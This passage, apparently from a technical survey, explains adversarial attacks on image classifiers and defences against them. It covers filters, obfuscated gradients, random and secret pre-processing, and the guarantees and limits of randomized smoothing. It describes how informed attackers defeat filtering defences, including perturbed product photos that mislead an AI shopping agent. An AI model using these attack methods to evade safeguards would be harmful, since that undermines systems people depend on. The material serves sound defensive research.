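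Good results are still useful where attackers cannot learn about or probe the defence, as in the 2017 competition, but they may not carry over from one task to another. *ARB4WM* (2026) tested filters on AI systems that control simulated machines from camera images. Filters helped when the attacker did not account for them, but performance recovered least on a task that involves balancing a thin pole, which a filter can blur along with the perturbation. Recovery also depended strongly on what the attacker knew. Kurakin and colleagues note that defences such as median filtering had already failed against informed attackers.

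## What happens when the attacker knows about the filter?

An attacker who knows about a filter can attack the filter and the classifier as one system. If the filter is linear, a matrix K can represent it, and the system's score for an image x is f(K·x). This is just another classifier, with adversarial perturbations of its own. By the chain rule, its gradient is

∇ₓ f(K·x) = Kᵀ ∇f

where ∇f is the original classifier's gradient at the filtered image. The transpose Kᵀ carries that gradient back through the filter to the original pixels. For a symmetric blur, Kᵀ is the same blur, so the attacker follows a blurred copy of the classifier's gradient. The Sobel filter also squares and takes a square root, and these steps have a gradient wherever the edge map is not exactly zero.

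For the linear classifier with independent weights, knowing about the filter triples the attack's effect. An attack that ignores a 3×3 averaging filter keeps a ninth of the effect it would have without the filter. An attacker who knows about the filter works with the weights Kᵀw, each of which is the average of nine original weights. These averages are typically a third as large as the original weights, so this attack keeps a third of its effect. On a 224×224 colour image, that is still about 100 times the typical effect of unfiltered random noise.

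A filter can nevertheless help. If the decision boundary lies where the score w·x is zero, the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches it is

without the filter: |w·x| / ‖w‖₁

with the filter: |w·(K·x)| / ‖Kᵀw‖₁

A filter makes the attacker's task harder only if it reduces the largest effect a perturbation of a given size can have on the score more than it reduces the score difference between classes. Halving all pixel values doesn't help, because it halves both. If the 3×3 average cuts that effect to a third and keeps 90% of the score difference, the attacker needs a perturbation 2.7 times as large. If neighbouring weights are nearly equal, averaging hardly reduces the effect. Retraining can also cancel the benefit, since the classifier may learn larger weights for whatever the filter has weakened.

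### Averaging and median filters

In *FAdeML*, where averaging filters had cancelled all five traffic-sign errors, Khalid and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter. They recomputed the attacks with the filter included, and the network misclassified the signs again, with slightly lower confidence. Stronger smoothing did not solve the problem, because accuracy improved only until the filter averaged 32 neighbouring pixels. Beyond that, the filter erased the features that distinguish the signs, and accuracy declined.

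This test changes how to read the large gains that filters show elsewhere. In 2021, Khalid and colleagues reported that low-pass filters raised top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest scores) from 10% to 89% under attacks that didn't account for the filter. Much of that gain may depend on the attacker not knowing about the filter.

The *FAdeML* test covered only five attacker-chosen errors on one network. In *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018) tested an attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They treated a 3×3 averaging filter as an extra convolution layer at the front of Inception V3 and allowed changes of up to 4 grey levels. The attack produced the chosen wrong class for 95.4% of the pictures.

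He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested median filtering and colour-depth reduction, the two main parts of feature squeezing. They drew 100 test images from each dataset, kept those the network classified correctly, and searched for the smallest perturbation of each that still caused an error after filtering. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations they found, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

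| Filter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median, 2×2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Median, 3×3 | 1.29 | – |
| Median, 5×5 | 0.61 | – |
| 3-bit colour | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| 1-bit colour | 3.86 | – |

The attack succeeded on every image in every case. The 3×3 median, which had done best in Xu and colleagues' tests on digits, gave no measurable protection. The small drop from 1.38 to 1.29 does not prove that the filter helped the attacker, because the search does not always find the smallest perturbation. The 5×5 median clearly helped the attacker, probably because such a wide window erases the thin strokes of a digit and so shrinks the differences between classes more than it shrinks the perturbation.

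Reducing colour depth worked better. The attacker needed nearly three times the distortion on digits with 1-bit colour, and more than four times on CIFAR-10 with 3-bit colour, though He and colleagues judged that these perturbations were still small. They also attacked the detector that compares the classifier's answers before and after filtering, and it was not much stronger than colour reduction alone.

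*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that attacks on the whole system can make a trained filter add noise to the attacked images instead of removing it. The paper's remedy is to train the filter against such attacks.

### Filters that hide the gradient

Some filters have no useful gradient. With 4-bit colour, for example, pixel values of 100 and 101 both become 102, so the computed gradient is zero. A larger change can still affect the output, since a value of 111 becomes 119. A gradient attack on such a filter makes no progress, so the measured robust accuracy is high even if harmful perturbations exist.

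Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this mistake was. They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which came about in three ways:

- Steps such as rounding made the gradient zero, undefined or misleading.
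- Random steps made the gradient different on every run.
- Very long chains of computation made it vanish or explode.

The attacks by Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. To handle rounding and similar steps, the attacks compute the gradient through a smooth function that resembles the filter. This gradient is good enough to guide the attack because most filters are meant to leave a picture looking much the same. The attacker still tests the result against the real filter.

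| Defence | Accuracy under the defenders' own attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several image transformations, ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The image transformations included JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, and PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean the image. Adversarial training, by contrast, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

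Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was a weaker defence than adversarial training alone. The combination had 80% accuracy in the encoding's original evaluation, but only 30% under the new attack. The network had been trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened, so the training did not prepare it for a stronger one.

The original results had contained a clue. Perturbations transferred from another model cut the combined defence's accuracy to 67%, although a white-box attack, with more information, should do at least as much damage. Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

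- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- Random search finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.

These checks matter for edge filters with thresholds, such as the SSCNets mask, whose 30% accuracy was measured against a one-step attack. When Borji replaced Canny with a differentiable edge detector, an informed attack cut accuracy to 0.3%.

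Recent tests of JPEG compression show the same gap between uninformed and informed attackers, though the defense doesn't always fail completely. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, but including JPEG in the attack raised it to 53.3%.

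Some newer pre-processing also holds up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested neural networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. One appeared robust only because its gradients were hidden, and its accuracy collapsed under adaptive attacks. Two others, built to produce realistic reconstructions, lost only a little accuracy. For one of these, attacks using the true gradient were generally among the most effective, as expected if the defence does not hide it. At ε = 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better, so the defence may still partly hide the true one.

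### Random filters

A random filter seems to offer a way out, because the attacker cannot know which version the system will use. The composed-classifier argument still applies. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that if T is a random transformation, the average output

F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

is a fixed function of the image. An attacker can estimate its gradient by averaging over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did for random resizing and padding.

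Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most random pre-processing defences were too weak to require averaging over many random draws at each step of an attack. They repeated earlier attacks on five of these defences but used one draw per step instead of 10 to 1,000. With more or smaller steps, the simpler attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of images. The effects of the random draws average out over the many steps of a long attack.

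More randomness makes the attacker's work harder, but it also confuses the classifier. The usual answer is to retrain the classifier on randomly transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection, and they illustrate the point with a problem small enough to solve exactly. Each input is a single number, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The classifier returns the sign of the number, and the attacker can shift the input by ε. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these results:

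| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random defence, same classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random defence, adjusted classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of correct answers that survive an attack, and by this measure the defence helps. But it also causes so many errors on unattacked inputs that robust accuracy, which counts all inputs, falls. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restore clean accuracy but cancel the defence's effect.

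Gao and colleagues applied up to six random transformations in a row to images from ten ImageNet classes. After retraining, clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the attacks' success rate also rose to nearly 100%. Added Gaussian noise also protected less after retraining, though it still gave some protection. In a separate ImageNet test with σ = 0.5, a targeted attack with 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 34.8% of the time without averaging and 40.3% with it.

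*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) also concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence unless the design has a principled reason for it. Randomized smoothing does, because its noise supports a guarantee against any attack within a stated limit.

Noise can also help without a guarantee. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) added noise to several copies of each recording and combined the resulting transcripts. Some versions also cleaned the noisy copies with a speech-enhancement filter. Their attacks accounted for the filter and averaged 16 gradients per step. Against the best version, an attacker needed perturbations about ten times as large to force even part of a chosen sentence into the transcript. One model's word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.7% to 8.1% at the lower noise level and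 to 15% at the higher.

Even tests in which the attacker knows about the defence may overstate how well complex random defences work. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) explains that attacks on defences which clean an image in many random steps need so much memory that testers have struggled to compute exact gradients. These defences are particularly vulnerable to attacks that use accurate gradients.

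### Secret filters and attackers without model access

Defenders can object that real attackers rarely know so much. *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) proposes hiding the filter behind a secret key and claims that approximating the filter is then "close to impossible".

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) tests how much protection a system gains from keeping common types of pre-processing secret. The attacker can submit images but sees only the predicted class. The table shows the average ℓ2 norm of the perturbations that one such attack needed against an ImageNet classifier. A larger norm means better protection.

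| Pre-processing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| 4-bit colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Neural compression | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| Neural denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |

Simple pre-processing hampered an attacker who didn't know about it, which qualifies the claim in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that attacks using only a model's final decisions are less affected by simple defences than other attacks are. But the four simple operations stopped protecting the model once the attacker accounted for them. With JPEG and 4-bit colour, the attacker even needed a smaller perturbation than with no filter. Only the neural networks still gave substantial protection, perhaps because the attack's method is better suited to simple operations.

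Pre-processing did not stay secret for long either. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify it in models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by testing guesses against the models' answers. On average, they needed 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG setting and 632 for an arbitrary resizing, or 49 for resizing if they considered only common sizes. They did not test Sobel filters, but a standard operator like Sobel would be an obvious guess for an attacker to test.

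An attacker may not need to know whether the filter is in use. Addad and colleagues designed a single attack to work with or without an averaging filter, and it produced the chosen error 98.4% of the time with the filter and 99.9% without it. An attack designed only for the filtered system succeeded 3.2% of the time when the filter was absent. Hiding the classifier was more effective than hiding the filter. An attack designed for four networks, with pixel changes of up to 16 grey levels, succeeded at least 98% of the time against each of them but only 34% of the time against a fifth network that it was not designed for.

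Lin and colleagues found a similar effect for JPEG settings. They used perturbations of ε = 8/255 on photographs containing text that the model had to read. With JPEG compression at quality 20 as the filter, accuracy was 70.6% under attacks designed for, at most, qualities of 60 to 95. It fell to 58.5% when they added an attack designed for qualities of 10 to 95.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for software that scans files. Only a few pre-processing choices are common, so attackers can often guess which ones a system uses. The paper proposes encrypting the input with a secret key before classification, so that attackers can't guess the pre-processing from a short list. Encryption would be hard to use on photographs because it destroys the similarities between neighbouring or matching patches that image classifiers depend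 on.

Secrecy and limited access can still make attacks harder. Gao and colleagues accept that random pre-processing helps against attackers who can make only a few queries. Athalye and colleagues argue, however, that a convincing test should assume the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can query it. Khalid and colleagues (2021) describe Sobel filtering and similar defences as very limited in scope, and say that attacks can break most of them without access to the model's internals.

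### Attacks that must survive a camera

A perturbation on a real object must still work when the distance, lighting and focus change. This makes the attack harder, but it also pushes the attacker towards the coarse patterns that a simple filter is least likely to remove, such as the dots on the lens sticker described earlier.

Lin and colleagues tested a digital version of this problem, in which an AI agent had to choose one of five products on a shopping page and the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product. The changes could be as large as 64/255, which made them visible, but people still recognized the products. The attacker did not know the defence but designed some of the perturbations to survive random compression, resizing, noise and blur.

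One of these perturbations made the agent choose the wrong product on 37 of 60 pages. It still worked on 31 after the website had halved the photo's size, compressed it and enlarged it again. JPEG compression, reduced colour depth and added noise, at settings that lowered clean accuracy by no more than 3 points, left the agent correct on at most 40% of the attacked pages. With a diffusion model, which adds noise and then reconstructs the image, the agent was correct on 85%, within the same limit on lost clean accuracy. The attacker had not prepared for a diffusion model, so the 85% does not measure how well this defence would work against an attacker who knew about it.

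## How does randomized smoothing produce a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing averages a classifier's answers over copies of the input with random noise added to every pixel value, whereas a blur averages neighbouring pixels of one image. Smoothing removes nothing from the input, and the noise it adds is large. At σ = 0.25 on the pixel scale from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, while many of the attacks in earlier sections change a pixel by at most 8.

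The shared name has a mathematical basis, because randomized smoothing also amounts to a blur, though it blurs the borders between classes rather than the picture. Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space, with a value of 1 if the base classifier labels it "cat" and 0 otherwise. Applying a Gaussian blur to these values gives, at each image x, the share of noisy copies of x that the classifier labels "cat".

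Suppose an input is a single number, and the base classifier returns "dog" for numbers between 0.02 and 0.03 and "cat" for all others. If the input is 0, an attacker needs a perturbation of only 0.02 to change the answer. But if σ is 0.25, at most 1.6% of the noisy copies of any input fall in the "dog" interval, so the majority vote is always "cat". Averaging over the noise removes small regions of error like this one.

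### The theorem

Let f be the base classifier and ε Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent for each pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return for a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + ε) = c )

Let pA be the probability of the winning class and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for x + δ whenever the ℓ2 norm of δ is smaller than

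R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 1 for 84% and 2 for 97.7%. With only two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). If σ is 0.25 and the classifier assigns 97.7% of noisy copies to the winning class, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or a chain of filters and networks. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as the black-box property that lets smoothing work with any classifier without modification. Because of this property, randomized smoothing was in 2019 the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet pictures.

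The radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly, and ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of Gaussian noise that smoothing adds.

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind with inequalities from differential privacy, a field that limits how much one person's record can affect a published result. They also trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee with tools from information theory. For the same votes, both guarantees certify a smaller radius than R.

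### The proof

The proof shows that the smoothed classifier's vote shares cannot change quickly as the image moves.

Adding δ to the image shifts all of its noisy copies by δ. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier f except how often it returns class A on noisy copies of the original image. The guarantee must therefore hold for the worst classifier with that frequency, which is the one that returns class A least often on the shifted copies.

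1. **Compare the two clouds.** At a point z, the density of the shifted cloud divided by the density of the original one is exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² ). This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.

2. **Build the worst classifier.** It must return A on a region that contains a share pA of the original cloud. To make that region as rare as possible in the shifted cloud, fill it with the points where the ratio is lowest, which are those farthest back along δ. Exchanging any of them for a point with a higher ratio would keep the share of the original cloud but raise the share of the shifted one. The worst region is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. This step is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.

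3. **Measure the loss.** Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so the flat boundary lies σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖. Class A keeps at least the share Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

4. **Do the same for the runner-up.** The reverse argument shows that its share can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ ).

5. **Compare the shares.** Class A still wins if Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ. Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the radius R.

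With σ = 0.25 and pA = 99%, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves class A with at least 87% of the votes, and one of length 0.5 leaves it with at least 63%. At length 0.58, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the prediction is no longer guaranteed.

No formula can guarantee a larger radius from the same information, because for any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-space classifier produces the same votes at x but a different answer at x + δ. Real networks are usually less fragile than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found an error within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images they tried, and within twice the radius for 53%. A stronger attack could find more errors.

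The worst case is a linear classifier. With two classes, smoothing leaves its answers unchanged, as in Gao and colleagues' one-number example, and R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to predict the distance to the closest error. For an ordinary network, this is only a prediction, and the closest error can be nearer. Smoothing turns the prediction into a guarantee, but it requires classifying by vote.

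### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues give separate procedures for predicting and certifying.

To predict, the system classifies n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes. A statistical test checks whether the winner's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance, and the system abstains if it could. If 100 votes are split between two classes and the permitted error rate is 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

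To certify, the system takes four steps:

1. It classifies a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and notes the most frequent class, A.
2. It classifies a fresh batch of 100,000 copies and counts the votes for A. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate towards whichever class had been lucky.
3. It computes a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above 50%, it returns class A and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

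The last step treats all the remaining votes as votes for a single rival class. This keeps the guarantee valid but can make the radius much smaller than necessary. If A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the shortened formula gives a radius of 0.06 at σ = 0.25, while the full formula gives 0.19. *RRISE* (2026) still starts from the shortened formula and the same kind of confidence bound.

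The table applies the procedure at σ = 0.25.

| Votes for A out of 100,000 | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49.5% | None (abstains) |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.06 |
| 80,000 | 79.6% | 0.21 |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 0.32 |
| 99,000 | 98.9% | 0.57 |
| 99,900 | 99.87% | 0.75 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

For 99,000 votes, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. Sampling error reduces the radius only slightly here, since a true pA of exactly 99% would give 0.58.

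Even if all 100,000 votes are for A, the certified radius is only 0.95, because we can conclude only that pA is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. The true radius would be infinite if f returned A for every possible image, since no perturbation could change the answer. Taking more samples raises the maximum certified radius very slowly, from 0.62 with 1,000 unanimous votes to 1.09 with a million. The maximum also grows in proportion to σ, but a larger σ lowers clean accuracy because noisier copies are harder to classify.

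The 99.9% confidence level accounts for random sampling error, not for anything the attacker does. For each image, the procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning a radius that is too large.

No perturbation shorter than R can make g return another class, but an attacker may still make the system abstain by using one only slightly shorter than R, which can bring the vote close to 50%. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. With 99,000 votes, for example, class A keeps at least 80% of the noisy copies for any perturbation of length up to 0.36, and a system that takes 100 votes would rarely abstain. This matters where abstaining is harmful, as it could be for a car that has to read a road sign.

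### What a radius means in pixels

Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. It fell to 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0, even though they chose the best noise level for each radius.

On a 224×224 colour image, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can spend it in many ways:

| Number of values changed | Largest equal change to each, in grey levels |
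|---|---|
| 1 | 127 |
| 100 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| All 150,528 | 0.33 |

An ordinary image file cannot store the last of these perturbations, because its values are whole numbers. Changing every value by one grey level produces a perturbation of length 1.52, about three times the radius of 0.5. Within that radius, the attacker can change about 11% of the values by one grey level each.

The attacks in earlier sections are far outside this range. FGSM with ε = 8/255 moves nearly every value by 8 grey levels, which produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 12. To certify a radius of 12 when 99% of the noisy copies agree, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 5.2, or more than 1,300 grey levels on the 0 to 255 scale. On the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures, certifying against the same attack would require noise with a standard deviation of about 190 grey levels.

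The mismatch arises even for inputs with few dimensions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies network traffic classifiers against changes to roughly 14 to 27 features. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.05 can have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.19 with 14 features and up to 0.26 with 27. The paper acknowledges that its certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 do not fully cover such an attack.

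### The barrier for ℓ∞ attacks

A perturbation that changes d values by at most r each has an ℓ2 norm of at most r√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For the 224×224 image, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of a third of a grey level. Gaussian noise suits the ℓ2 norm because it is equally strong in every direction, so it seemed possible that another kind would suit ℓ∞ better. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise would give natural guarantees for other norms.

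Three papers from 2020 found that randomized smoothing cannot do much better for ℓ∞. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves this for noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, using a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who raises every value by r raises the total by r·d. The noise in the total mostly cancels, so its standard deviation is only σ√d. Raising each value by about σ/√d is therefore enough to shift the total by one standard deviation.

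For the 224×224 image and σ = 0.25, the noise in the sum of the pixel values has a standard deviation of 97. If 99% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold, the threshold is 2.33 × 97 = 226 above the clean image's total. The attacker can raise the total to the threshold by adding 0.0015, or 0.38 grey levels, to each of the 150,528 values.

Changing the shape of the noise hardly helps, because a sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian whatever distribution they come from. Kumar and colleagues give this upper limit on the ℓ∞ radius:

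r ≤ σ/(2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB )

With pA = 99% and pB = 1%, the limit is about three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies, or 1.2 grey levels in the example. Noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range certifies a much smaller ℓ∞ radius, which shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d and stays below 0.002 grey levels in the example.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise, including noise that is correlated between pixels. If the noisy copies of x and x + δ are easy to tell apart, some base classifier will tell them apart, and its smoothed version will change its answer. A guarantee for every base classifier therefore requires enough noise to make the copies hard to tell apart for every allowed δ. Blum, Dick and colleagues prove that the variance of this noise must grow in proportion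 to d for at least 99% of the pixel values.

Suppose a scheme must certify ℓ∞ perturbations of 8 grey levels on the 224×224 image whenever the winner leads by more than 50 percentage points. By Blum and colleagues' formula, the noise must have a typical size of at least 155 grey levels per value, whatever its distribution. Gaussian noise would need about 4,600. The proof does not optimize its constants, so this gap may come partly from the proof and partly from the Gaussian. But both figures grow with √d, and Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best possible method.

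*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the result to schemes that use a different noise distribution for each image. A certificate that depends only on how often the classifier is right under noise cannot give useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√d.

Enlarging a picture need not make it harder to certify. Suppose a 56×56 picture is enlarged to 224×224. A classifier can average each block of 16 pixels, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of four, so it can tolerate four times as much noise. The ℓ2 radius and √d both grow by a factor of four, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about noise and resolution. The ratio σ/√d limits the ℓ∞ radius, and the only way to raise that ratio is to add more noise than the classifier can handle.

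*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar limit for the ℓ2 radius, equal to 5/√d times a length that grows with the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that length is about σ√d, so the square roots cancel and the limit is about 5σ for an image of any size.

### Ways around the barrier

All of these proofs assume that the certificate uses only vote shares. The sum-of-pixels classifier is a worst case, and extra information about the classifier can rule it out.

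In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) also estimate the gradient of the winner's vote share from the same kind of noisy copies. A half-space classifier has the steepest gradient possible for its vote share. If the measured gradient is smaller, the real classifier cannot be a half-space, and the certified ℓ2 radius grows. They prove that if one could measure derivatives of every order, the certificate would cover the exact region where class A keeps more than half of the votes. The impossibility proofs therefore do not apply to this approach. In practice they used only the gradient, which improved ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10 but gave small gains in the general ℓ2 radius.

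*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a limit on how fast the base classifier's output can change. The resulting radius is always at least as large as the standard one, but the method can't be used with a base classifier about which nothing is known.

In *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (September 2026), Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar show that discarding some of the noisy copies before the vote, for example those on which the classifier is unsure, can invalidate the certificate. Their radii are all ℓ2 radii, and they do not claim to weaken the ℓ∞ barrier.

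Suppose a system discards nine copies in ten, and class A receives 90% of the remaining votes. Then 9% of all the copies were both kept and classified as A. The proof applies to the 9%, because the share of copies that are kept can also change when the image changes. Using 90% in the formula may give too large a radius.

Their smallest counterexample uses a single number as the input and σ = 1. The system labels noisy copies below −1 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but by symmetry the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Using shares of all copies, including the discarded ones (18.4% for label 0 and 13.6% for label 1), gives the correct radius of 0.1.

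The error also occurs in practice. Khilji and colleagues examined published code that keeps a copy only if the classifier is more than 90% confident. By the code's method, 60.1% of CIFAR-10 test images are correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25. A valid calculation for the same system gives 32.0%, and ordinary smoothing, which discards no copies, gives 39.2%. Khilji and colleagues also searched 128 images and confirmed 12 cases in which the answer changed inside the reported radius.

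The ordinary formula remains valid when some copies are discarded if the kept copies form a convex set, meaning that every point on a line between two kept images is also kept. Images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 255 form such a set. The formula also remains valid if a fixed filter or denoiser processes every copy without discarding any, because the filter or denoiser becomes part of the base classifier.

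### Do certificates amount to security?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates do not yet make a system secure and may give users false confidence. Their central objection is that an answer can be certified even when it is wrong. A classifier that returned "cat" for every image, with 75% of the votes each time, would certify every image and be wrong about most of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate for the wrong class.

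This is correct, and it limits what an operator can conclude from a single radius. But the certificate provides some protection if the size of the attacker's perturbation has a known limit. Suppose no attacker can add a perturbation longer than 0.5, and an image arrives with a certified radius of 0.57. The original image lies within that radius, so g gives it the same answer. The operator cannot tell whether an attack took place, but knows that if one did, it did not change the result. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant against an attacker with a known limit.

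Certified wrong answers are harder to produce than uncertified ones. If the original image is certified for the right class within a radius of 0.57, and the attacked image is certified for a wrong class within a radius of 0.3, the two regions cannot overlap, so the perturbation must be at least 0.87 long. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but it gives little indication of whether the answer for any one unlabelled image is correct.

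A second objection is that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, since no perturbation within the certified radius can succeed. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, but an attacker who has the model can compute the radii anyway. Knowing the radius may shorten the search for a successful perturbation outside it, but can't make one inside it succeed. The fixed filters in earlier sections offer no such guarantee.

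The objection about norms is harder to answer. An ℓ2 certificate covers only tiny ℓ∞ perturbations, as the dimension barrier implies, and it covers almost no rotations or shifts. For example, if a picture contains one vertical edge, 224 pixels tall with a contrast of 100 grey levels, moving the picture sideways by one pixel is a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 10. A person would barely notice this change, but an attacker could choose it. Cullen and colleagues call for certificates that match realistic threats or cover several kinds at once, and note that many current radii are too small to rule out imperceptible perturbations.

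They also criticize how researchers test and present certificates. Most results come from a few standard datasets, and a radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart images of different classes are. Research code has not had the kind of review that cryptographic software receives. They fear that operators will neglect other protections because of the word "guarantee", a result they call "security theater".

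They agree that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but think that misunderstanding is likely enough to outweigh it. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and the paper includes no measurements to support it. The risk of misunderstanding is easier to reduce than the mathematical limits are. An operator can report each certificate with its norm, its radius in grey levels and the share of images that receive one. For the ImageNet classifier above, the operator would tell users that 49% of test images are provably safe from changes averaging a third of a grey level per value.

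## Can filtering and added noise be combined, and what does it cost to run?

Randomized smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognize very noisy images, which is why Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Alternatively, the system can add the noise first and then filter each noisy copy, which can remove most of the noise before the classifier runs.

### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

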